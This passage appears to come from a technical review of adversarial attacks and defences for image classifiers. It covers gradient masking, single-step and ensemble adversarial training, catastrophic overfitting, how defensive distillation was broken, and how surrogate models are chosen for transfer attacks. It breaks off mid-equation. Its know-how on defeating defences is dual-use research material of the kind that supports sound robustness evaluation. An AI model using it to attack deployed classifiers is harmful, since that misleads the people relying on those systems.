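In the one-pixel example, where a shift of $t$ changes the loss by $t-t^3$ and the budget is 2, a random step of $\alpha=1$ leads to $t=1$ or $t=-1$. The slope is $1-3t^2=-2$ at both points, so the gradient step decreases $t$. From $t=-1$ it reaches $t=-2$, where the loss is highest. From $t=1$ it returns to the original image, which leaves the loss unchanged. The attack therefore works half the time on this model, while FGSM never works.

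On ImageNet, the Step-LL version with $\alpha=\epsilon/2$ raised the white-box error of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, above every transferred attack tested. The transferred Step-LL attack had already shown that white-box Step-LL missed adversarial examples on at least 9.7% of images. Adding the random step, a small change to the white-box attack, raised that lower bound to 38.2%, about four times as high.

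The attack with the random step also beat an attack that took two gradient steps, by 64.8% to 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues infer that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the attack with two gradient steps did better.

In all of these reversals, the black-box attack outperformed a single-step white-box attack. This does not show that gradients are useless on such models in general, and Kurakin and colleagues already knew that multi-step attacks could fool theirs. If an evaluator had reported the multi-step result as the model's white-box robustness, the black-box attack would not have seemed stronger.

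### The same comparison on digits

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with small networks, using a budget of 0.3 for both FGSM training and the attacks. Networks A, B and C are convolutional, and D is fully connected. The last column gives the loss under FGSM as a share of the loss under an iterative attack, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training.

| Model | FGSM, white-box | R+FGSM, white-box | Strongest transferred FGSM | FGSM's share of the loss |
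|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 17% → 0% |
| B | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 25% → 8% |
| B without input dropout | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% | 23% → 1% |
| C | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% | 25% → 0% |
| D | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% | 49% → 16% |

Four of the five models, all but B, show the reversal. B starts with a layer of input dropout, which deletes a random fifth of the pixels during training. Without that layer, the same architecture shows the reversal too, which is close to a controlled experiment because only one layer changed. The researchers think the random deletions make the training perturbations more varied, so that a single bend in the loss is no longer enough to make them fail. But input dropout helped A, C and D only marginally. It also slowed B's training and, according to earlier work the researchers cite, reduces accuracy on ImageNet. Even in B, FGSM's share of the loss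 fell by two thirds, so some masking can be present without a reversal.

Model C is the opposite kind of exception, because the random step improves the white-box attack from 3.7% to 17.1%, but FGSM examples from an ordinary model B reach 29.3%. R+FGSM therefore fails on at least 12.2% of the images even though adversarial examples exist for them. An attack can beat plain FGSM and still be affected by the masking.

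Tramèr and colleagues then trained model A on R+FGSM for 100 epochs (passes over the training data). The trained model labelled more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% under twenty-step PGD. Training had worked against R+FGSM in much the same way as it had against the earlier single-step attack.

### Why the two MNIST results differ

The results for these models conflict with Papernot and colleagues' finding. Both groups trained digit classifiers on FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 0.3 and attacked them at the same size. One group found a reversal of 0.4 points, while the other found reversals of 6.6 to 25.6 points on every model except B.

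The surrogates may account for much of this. Papernot and colleagues simulated an attacker with almost no data, who starts with 100 or 150 digits and gets more labels by querying the model. In the MetaMind experiment, the better of two such surrogates reached 81% accuracy on MNIST, which is poor for that dataset. Tramèr and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks on the defended model's own training set. A weak surrogate would make the reversal at 0.3 look small, and could also explain why only 10.30% of the transferred examples succeeded at 0.4. The choice of source model made a large difference for model C, which was fooled on 9.8% of images by FGSM examples from A and on 29.3% by those from B.

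Two findings count against this explanation. At 0.3, attacks from surrogates built the same way fooled MetaMind's undefended network on most images and the classifier trained at 0.15 on 38.54%. Papernot and colleagues also found, on traffic signs, that a surrogate's accuracy was not strongly related to how well its perturbations transferred.

The defended models may also have differed. Model B avoided the reversal because of one layer, and the two groups trained their models differently. Papernot and colleagues trained on FGSM examples after each ordinary batch. Tramèr and colleagues computed FGSM examples from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. One classifier may have ended near the robust solution and the others near the degenerate one. A multi-step attack on Papernot and colleagues' classifier would have helped to show which solution it was near, but their experiment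 used only FGSM.

Their conclusion about larger perturbations was too general. Model C was trained on perturbations of 0.3, but a transfer attack of the same size still fooled it on almost 30% of images.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' own remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which the perturbed images in each batch come either from the model being trained or from one of several fixed models trained beforehand. Training cannot weaken the perturbations from a fixed model, because its parameters don't change.

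"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports the highest error from twenty transfer attacks crafted on models that had played no part in the training. For Inception ResNet v2, this error fell from 34.5% with ordinary adversarial training to 27.0% with ensemble adversarial training, compared with 20.2% on unaltered images. The white-box Step-LL error was 26.0%, so the transfer error exceeded it by one point, down from 13.1 points with ordinary adversarial training. For an Inception v3 trained with three fixed models, the white-box error was higher than the transfer error, at 43.3% and 33.4%. Most of that change came from the white-box attack becoming much stronger. Step-LL reached 18% of the iterative attack's loss on this network, up from 7% with ordinary adversarial training and close to the 19% on a network without adversarial training.

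The results on MNIST were more mixed. C's error rate under the strongest transfer attack fell from 29.3% to 14.5% with three fixed models. D's rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed model, but fell to 29.8% with three.

The Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, where other competitors attacked it without access to its parameters. Its success depended on the transfer attacks available at the time. In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that later attacks transfer much better because they add momentum, vary the input image, or favour the gradients that pass through a residual network's skip connections. The strongest, by Wu and colleagues, raised the model's error from 27.0% to 78% at 16/255, practically the same budget as before.

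In 2017, the white-box and black-box errors of 26.0% and 27.0% nearly agreed, but both were about fifty percentage points too low. Both attacks were weak, so comparing them could not reveal gradient masking. According to the same note, multi-step adversarial training now works on ImageNet and has replaced the ensemble method.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step training takes a lot of computation, so researchers kept trying to make single-step training work, an effort called fast adversarial training. Its main obstacle is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes this as a sudden drop to 0% in robustness against multi-step attacks within a few epochs, while robustness against FGSM rises rapidly. This is the same degenerate solution, observed during training rather than afterwards.

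*Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares two CIFAR-10 models trained with the same procedure, only one of which collapsed. The table gives their accuracies, with a budget of 8/255 for both training and attack. SPSA, the query attack from the earlier sections, uses 256 samples per gradient estimate here.

| Model trained on FGSM | Unaltered images | FGSM | SPSA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
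| Did not collapse | 67.0% | 33.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On the collapsed model, the query attack beats FGSM by 71 points but loses to PGD by two. An evaluator who uses FGSM as the white-box attack therefore sees a reversal, with the black-box attack outperforming the white-box one. An evaluator who uses PGD sees no reversal, and the 0% robustness measured with PGD is correct.

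A third model, trained at 16/255, correctly labelled 88.5% of FGSM images at that budget but only 71.0% of unaltered ones. This is probably because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Kurakin and colleagues had called this label leaking, and Tramèr and colleagues used predicted labels on MNIST to avoid it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a related explanation of the collapse, that the model overfits to a trigger like the planted pattern that makes a backdoored network give a chosen answer.

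The collapse happens partway through training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared the average loss under FGSM and PGD at 8/255 as a CIFAR-10 network trained. The two losses were similar after 4,000 iterations. After 60,000, PGD reached a far higher loss, and the loss surface had developed a sharp bend near the images. The network's raw scores for single-step and multi-step examples had begun to diverge after about 8,000 iterations. Neither change occurred when they trained the same architecture on PGD. One of their remedies adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference between single-step and multi-step scores.

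In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the parameters every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to zero. Finer-grained measurements showed that this similarity began to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness did, a lead too short for a once-per-epoch check to catch.

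Pan also measured training loss and accuracy under PGD along a straight line from a running average of the parameters, which had stayed robust, to the current parameters of the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' two solutions and also shows that a network can drift from the robust one to the degenerate one with almost no change in training loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) suggests that the network forgets features that several classes share, since the paper's measure of their use falls sharply after the collapse.

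Multi-step attacks can also miss the failure if they are weak enough. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. Three steps of that size, starting from the original image, cannot reach the full budget of 8/255. PGD can overstate robustness even with many more steps. After two runs of another single-step method in the same paper collapsed, the models kept about 25% accuracy under fifty-step PGD but only 7.5% under AutoAttack, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 17% of the images.

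There are now many remedies for this collapse. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in 2020 that a random start can prevent it, and that training much like the R+FGSM attempt above can match multi-step training if the step sizes are well chosen and training stops early. Later methods use larger noise, adapt the step size, reuse perturbations from earlier epochs or penalize curvature in the loss. Pan resets the parameters to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this rule ended in collapse, but Pan notes that with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

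Pan and Yao compared more than twenty training methods on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 50.5% for PGD training with averaged parameters, and trained in less than half the time. Other single-step methods remain unstable. ELLE, which penalizes departures from a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce that spread. Under ten-step PGD, the standard deviation was only 3.5 points. Pan and Yao used ten-step PGD to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run, so they could have selected one with masked gradients.

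Some developers of single-step defences now run black-box attacks to rule out gradient masking. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) tests its defence with transferred adversarial examples and two query attacks, SPSA and Square. The transferred examples reduced accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10 the defence kept 56.59% accuracy under SPSA and 53.62% under Square, and the paper takes the Square result as evidence that the defence does not rely on gradient masking. For most of the defences compared, Square was weaker than 500-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, but stronger on MNIST, where PGD had therefore missed some adversarial examples.

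## Defensively distilled models

Defensive distillation is a training method meant to make a classifier's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. In early tests it stopped almost every attack, but in 2016 researchers fooled distilled models both with perturbations crafted on an ordinary surrogate and with a white-box attack that used a different loss. A distilled model's gradient is often exactly zero, whereas single-step training leaves a model with gradients that point the wrong way.

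### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns the raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits $z_i$ by a number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose three classes have logits of 20, 10 and 0. At the usual temperature of 1, the first class gets a probability of 99.995%. At $T=10$, the three classes get 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly but keeps the classes in the same order.

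Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same architecture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
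2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The researchers expected soft labels to keep the second network from overfitting its training images. They also showed that for fixed logits, the derivatives of the softmax output shrink as $T$ rises. Their intuition was that this lower sensitivity would remain after step 4, because the weights don't change when the temperature does, but they left a formal analysis to future work.

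### The first evaluations

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a white-box attack that uses derivatives to pick a few pixels and changes each by a large amount. The attack could alter up to 112 input values and had to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. For each dataset, they took 100 images and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image.

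| Distillation temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.37 percentage points. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested FGSM on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on less than 1.5% against one distilled at $T=100$.

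All of these were white-box attacks. The 2015 paper mentions that adversarial examples transfer between models, but uses this to justify assuming that the attacker has access to the network. It doesn't test a transfer attack. It also states that an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to adapt to it.

### How the gradient disappears

Training changes the logits, which were held fixed in the argument about sensitivity. At $T=100$, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to produce logits about 100 times larger to get the same probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T=100$. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer divides these large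 logits.

Suppose the correct class leads every other class by 1,000. During training, the softmax receives a lead of 10, and each wrong class gets about $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, of the probability. At test time, each wrong class should get $e^{-1000}$, roughly $10^{-434}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero for each wrong class and exactly 1 for the correct class.

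The derivative of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label, where the label $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives the gradient at the pixels:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i,\qquad \nabla_x L=\sum_i (p_i-y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Here $p_i-y_i$ is $1-1=0$ for the correct class and $0-0=0$ for every other class. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, even if the logits depend strongly on the pixels, and FGSM returns the original image.

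For most of these images, the largest logit led the others by less than 1,000, since the lead can't exceed the sum of the logits' absolute values. But a lead of about 104 is enough to make the softmax underflow in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 745 is enough in 64-bit arithmetic.

The 2015 measurements fit this account. Distillation at $T=100$ raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this to mean that the model was smoother. They also reported the network's average confidence on CIFAR-10, counting confidence as zero for misclassified images. At $T=20$ this average was 81.06% and the accuracy was 81.39%, so confidence on correctly labelled images averaged about 99.6%. A network this confident has a flat output around most images, even when an adversarial example is close by.

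Step 4 of the procedure can't make a model more robust. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the second network assigns the same labels at $T=1$ as at $T=100$ and has the same adversarial examples. Any real robustness must come from the training in the first three steps.

### Crafting the perturbation on a surrogate

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation again in the 2016 paper that introduced the term "gradient masking". They distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each with FGSM, both directly and through a surrogate trained on the distilled network's labels, as in their attack on MetaMind.

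The white-box attack failed and the transfer attack succeeded at all three temperatures. The paper plots the success rates against $\epsilon$ but doesn't list them, so the experiment shows that the transfer attack was stronger without giving an exact lower bound on obscurity. Both attacks used FGSM with the same budgets but took the gradient from different sources, so neither a larger budget nor a better search algorithm explains why the transfer attack outperformed the white-box attack.

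The surrogate had a usable gradient because it learned only from the distilled network's labels, which contain no information about the temperature or the size of the logits. The researchers trained the surrogate normally, so nothing pushed its logits to extreme values. They suggested that distillation reduces the gradients near the training points and that the undistilled surrogate still has the gradients FGSM needs.

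Carlini and Wagner ran a stronger transfer attack in a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They reasoned that an example that barely fools the surrogate may fail on another network, so they kept perturbing until the wrong class led all others by a margin $\kappa$ in the surrogate's logits. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at $\kappa=20$. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required $\kappa=40$ to reach 100%.

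*EAD* (2017) reports a lower success rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack against a distilled MNIST network, with a peak of nearly 88%, also at $\kappa=40$. This may be partly because the attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. The paper's own attack, which also penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the perturbation, reached nearly 99% at $\kappa=50$, also with random target classes. These results confirm that examples transfer to distilled networks, but the success rates can't be compared with FGSM's at 0.3, because none of these attacks had a fixed budget and a larger margin generally needs a larger perturbation.

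### Attacking the logits

If the softmax destroys the gradient, a white-box attacker can take the gradient before the softmax. In their first paper, Carlini and Wagner modified JSMA to divide the distilled network's logits by $T$, which restores the probabilities seen in training, and changed how JSMA selects pixels. On MNIST at $T=100$, the modified attack made the network predict the target class on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. They note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

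The second paper does without the softmax altogether. To move an image to a target class $t$, the attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x')-z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The inner term is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, so it contains no probability that could underflow. Carlini and Wagner used this loss in three attacks, each for a different norm, and all three found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

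The 100% success rate is informative because the perturbations were small; a large enough change can turn any image into another. On the distilled MNIST network, the $\ell_\infty$ attack needed an average change of 0.14 to reach the easiest wrong class. Given that average, fewer than half of the images can have needed more than 0.3, the budget at which FGSM had succeeded on under 1.5%. The two results come from separately trained networks of the same design. If the networks were alike, FGSM had missed adversarial examples on at least about half of the images.

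Distillation also improved robustness much less when measured with the new attack. Measured with JSMA, it had raised the average number of input values an attacker must change on MNIST by 790%. Carlini and Wagner's attack in the same norm needed to change 8.5 pixels on the ordinary network and 10 on the distilled one, an increase of 18%. They then trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as before, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by their $\ell_2$ attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

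Using logits is not enough by itself, since the original version of JSMA used them and also fails on distilled networks. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if that pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the network has no chance of predicting that class. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences along with all the others. The new loss avoids the problem by comparing the target's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

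### Using only the label

Brendel and colleagues confirmed the result without using gradients from either the distilled network or a surrogate. They trained distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's code, then attacked them with their decision-based Boundary Attack, which uses only the top label. That label is the same at every test temperature, so saturated probabilities can't affect this attack, though they could stall a score-based one.

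The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation each attack found, as the squared $\ell_2$ length divided by the number of input values. Each figure is a median over 1,000 images.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $4.2\times10^{-2}$ | fails | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ | $4.2\times10^{-3}$ | $5.6\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |

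The Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations on the distilled networks than FGSM needed on the ordinary ones. Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbation sizes for distilled and ordinary networks as fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

That describes MNIST better than CIFAR-10. Square roots of the squared lengths show that the distilled network needed perturbations 8% longer on MNIST and 52% longer on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack, aimed at random wrong classes, shows the same pattern, with increases of 25% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have made the CIFAR-10 network slightly more robust, although the perturbations stayed tiny. Both groups compared only one pair of networks per dataset, so the differences could also come from chance variation between training runs.

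### A missing gradient and a misleading one

Gradient size alone is enough to raise suspicion about a distilled model, because so many values are close to zero. Checking gradient size would not have worked for the Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks, whose gradients were larger than normal. Taking more gradient steps made the attack on that network much stronger, but it doesn't help against a distilled model if the gradient is zero at every point the attack visits. A random start helps only if it lands outside the flat region.

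Distillation also differs from single-step training in how an attacker can get around the masking. L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm that Szegedy and colleagues used in the first attacks on deep networks, fails on distilled networks with the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner found that it works again with their loss on the logits, or if the attacker divides the logits by $T$. This is close to a controlled experiment, because only the loss changes while the model and optimizer stay the same. After single-step training, the logits themselves respond differently to single-step and multi-step perturbations, so removing the softmax would not remove the curvature.

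Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. Dividing the logits by $T$ stops the gradient from vanishing, yet FGSM still fails, and Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why. Underflow also explains the results at $T=5$ much less well than those at $T=100$. If the logits grow in proportion to the temperature, their absolute values at $T=5$ would add up to about 29 on average. A lead of 29 would leave a wrong class with a probability near $10^{-13}$, which 32-bit arithmetic can store easily, and FGSM needs only the sign of the gradient. Distilled networks may also have gradients that send a single large step in the wrong direction, but none of these experiments tested that.

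### Extended distillation

The inventors of the defence accepted both criticisms. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel write that the original method destroys the gradients that attacks need instead of reducing the model's errors. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the inflated logits. It passes on the first network's uncertainty in another way.

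They run the first network 20 times on each training image with dropout switched on, so that a random selection of its units is missing each time, and measure how much the logits vary. The second network has an additional "outlier" class. If $\sigma(x)$ is the variance for an image and $\sigma_{\max}$ the largest variance in the training set, the new label is

$$k_{\text{outlier}}=\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},\qquad k_{\text{correct}}=1-\alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},$$

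with zero for all other classes. They set $\alpha=0.9$, so an image with half the maximum variance gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for the correct one. An extra term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations. An attack succeeds only if the network chooses a wrong class other than the outlier class.

On MNIST, the new network labelled 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It assigned fewer than 1% of them to the outlier class. White-box attacks with a fast gradient method and JSMA mostly failed while the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length stayed below 4, but an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings.

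Papernot and McDaniel then tested for gradient masking with transfer attacks. They trained surrogates with the same architecture and data as the defended model, some undefended and some with the new defence. Perturbations from both kinds of surrogate fooled the defended model about as often as the white-box attacks did. They concluded that the new version is less likely to suffer from gradient masking, but called their evaluation preliminary.

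The undefended surrogates are the more informative test for masking, because a surrogate trained with a defence that masks gradients may have the same masking, and an attack on it would then fail for the same reason as the white-box attack. A defended surrogate is still useful for crafting perturbations that take the outlier class into account. An undefended surrogate has no such class, so the defended model may classify examples crafted on it as outliers. This could explain why the model detected transferred examples somewhat more often than white-box ones. The fast gradient attack has a similar weakness even in the white-box setting, because it raises the loss for the correct class without steering away from the outlier class. Agreement between the white-box and transfer results could therefore mean that both attacks were weak.

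The 2017 paper includes no query attack, and independent tests of extended distillation are hard to find. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the method as less likely to suffer from gradient masking, but it repeats the inventors' conclusion without adding an experiment. The evidence for the method still seems to be the inventors' own tests on one small digit classifier.

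## Choosing a surrogate model and crafting the transfer attack

A transfer attack can expose gradient masking only if its surrogate shares enough weaknesses with the defended model. Ideally, the surrogate's perturbations would fool the defended model if that model were not truly robust. The choice of surrogate matters when the transfer attack fails. If the transfer attack beats the white-box attack, the surrogate needs no justification, because every misclassified image within the perturbation budget is a real adversarial example.

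Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model masks its gradients. If it does, a transfer attack from a good surrogate has an 80% chance of beating the white-box attack, and one from a poor surrogate has a 5% chance. If it doesn't, neither transfer attack will beat the white-box attack. If the attack from the good surrogate fails, the probability of masking drops from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or 17%. If the attack from the poor surrogate fails, the probability only drops to 49%. The two failures look the same in a table of results, even though the second provides almost no evidence against masking.

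### Similar in what respect?

Carlini and colleagues advise starting with a surrogate that is as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise recommends matching the target's architecture and using whatever else the attacker knows about the target, such as its size or optimizer.

Papernot and colleagues tested how much the surrogate's architecture matters by training nine surrogates for one digit classifier, all from the same 150 starting images, and crafting FGSM examples with a budget of 0.4. The surrogate with the same architecture as the classifier fooled it on 75.7% of images. The other eight fooled it on 43.5% to 66.0%, and removing all the convolutional layers lowered the success rate most. They concluded that architecture has a limited impact, which is reasonable for an attacker who only needs to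 fool the model on 43% of images. But an evaluator looking for gradient masking needs the transfer attack to beat another attack, and a difference of 32 percentage points can easily determine whether it does.

The surrogate's accuracy probably matters too. Across the nine digit surrogates, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is 0.88. Some of that correlation comes from differences in architecture, since a network without convolutional layers is likely to be worse at both. The traffic-sign result mentioned earlier suggests that accuracy doesn't matter, but it comes from only three surrogates. A surrogate that classifies ordinary images badly is therefore a poor basis for a negative result.

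Maximizing similarity would ultimately mean using a second copy of the defended model, including its defence. If the defence masks gradients, the copy's gradients will probably be just as misleading. The ImageNet networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied show this effect. Single-step training made them weaker sources against other, undefended networks, by 6 to 8 percentage points. Even against the undefended Inception v3, the Inception v3 with single-step training was a weaker source (36.4%) than the two undefended networks with a different architecture (42.1% and 43.8%).

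In one exception, the trained Inception ResNet v2 fooled the trained Inception v3 on 35.9% of images, about as often as the undefended sources did, although it was a weak source against everything else. So sharing a defence with the target doesn't always make a surrogate less effective. It did in the opposite direction, where the trained Inception v3 fooled the trained Inception ResNet v2 on 25.7% of images, compared with 30% or more for each undefended source.

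A surrogate should resemble the defended model in its data, task and remaining weaknesses, but not in the part the evaluator suspects of masking gradients. Often nobody knows in advance which part that is, which is the main reason to use several surrogates.

### The candidates

If a defence adds a component to an existing classifier, the classifier without that component is a ready-made surrogate. Attacks on it reliably produce examples that it misclassifies with high confidence. This worked reasonably well against a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues crafted high-confidence examples on the undefended classifier, and these reduced the defended version's accuracy on ImageNet to 15% at a budget of 2/255, but a query attack on the whole system reduced it to 0%.

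For defences that change how a model is trained, the natural surrogate is the same architecture retrained without the defence. This takes one ordinary training run, and the surrogate cannot inherit masking that the defensive training caused. If the architecture itself masks gradients, for instance because it rounds its internal values, the retrained copy will mask them too.

Tramèr and colleagues write that transfer attacks on adversarially trained models are stronger when the surrogate has a different architecture. Their evidence is much better on MNIST than on ImageNet. For four of the five digit classifiers described earlier, the strongest source was an undefended network of a different architecture. Model C misclassified 11.9% of examples from an undefended network of its own architecture and 29.3% of those from B. For model D, the rates were 21.8% from its own architecture and 32.1%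 from A. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 35.6% of examples from an undefended Inception v3 and 36.3% from Inception v4, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues don't explain the pattern. Early in adversarial training, a model may still resemble an undefended network of the same architecture, and so learn to resist that network's perturbations in particular.

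The surrogate's architecture can also differ too much from the target's, as the weak transfer from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer showed. The most useful general result comes from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which compared more than 30 transfer methods on ImageNet. For methods that modify how the attack computes its gradient, transformers generally made better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks.

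Carlini and colleagues recommend **a PGD-trained model** as a strong source of transferable examples. Its gradients are usually informative, and it is nearly essential if the defended model may be partly robust, but it is a poor choice against an ordinary model.

The attacker can also use an ensemble, maximizing the average loss of several surrogates. A perturbation that fools all of them should depend less on the quirks of any one. Carlini and colleagues consider this more effective than using a single source, but results vary. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked their ensemble-trained models from three surrogates together, the attack was no stronger than attacks from the three individually. Another defence pads and resizes each image by random amounts. Its inventors built a surrogate from 21 fixed combinations of padding and size, and in a replication by Uesato and colleagues the defended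 model kept 36% accuracy against the resulting attack. An attack that drew new random amounts at every step reduced its accuracy to 1%. The 21 members were all versions of one network, so the perturbation may have fitted those particular versions.

An evaluator can build a surrogate by labeling a set of inputs with the defended model and training an ordinary network on those labels, as Papernot and colleagues did for MetaMind's network and for distilled networks. Training on these labels does not transfer any gradient masking to the surrogate.

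The choice of inputs is important. Random noise did not work for Papernot and colleagues, whose surrogates learned nothing from it. They started with a few real images and repeatedly added shifted copies,

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big).$$

Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the label that the defended model gives to $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]$ contains the derivatives of the surrogate's output for that label with respect to each pixel. The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1. Each round copies every image, moves the copy in the direction that changes this output fastest, labels it with the defended model, and retrains the surrogate. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. After nine rounds on MNIST, a surrogate agreed with the defended network on 78% of test images, or 89% if the sign of $\lambda$ alternated periodically.

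*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression both work as surrogates for every type of classifier studied except decision trees, so the surrogate doesn't have to be a neural network. The data and computation needed to train it are a bigger obstacle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that imitating a large model takes huge amounts of both, and that only a handful of companies could have done it for the language model GPT-3. An evaluator of an image classifier usually has the original training set, which makes training a surrogate much easier.

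### The High-level Guided Denoiser

The undefended baseline is the most convenient surrogate, but it can fail badly, as the competition-winning denoising network mentioned earlier shows. This network, the High-level Guided Denoiser by Liao and colleagues, leaves an existing classifier $m$ unchanged and puts a second network $t$ in front of it, so the defended model computes $m(t(x))$. The network $t$ is an autoencoder, which takes an image and returns an image. It is trained on adversarial images so that the classifier's logits for the cleaned image match those for the original, unperturbed image. "High-level" refers to comparing logits instead of pixels.

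One of the tests that Liao and colleagues described as white-box was in fact a transfer attack with the bare classifier $m$ as the surrogate. In Uesato and colleagues' replication, this attack left 75% accuracy, almost the same as without an attack, while PGD on the whole system left 0%. Both attacks had a budget of 2/255.

The surrogate shares every parameter of $m$ with the defended model, so it seems about as similar as a surrogate can be. The chain rule shows what is missing. The gradient of the full system is

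$$\nabla_x L\big(m(t(x)),y\big)=J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(m(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=t(x)},$$

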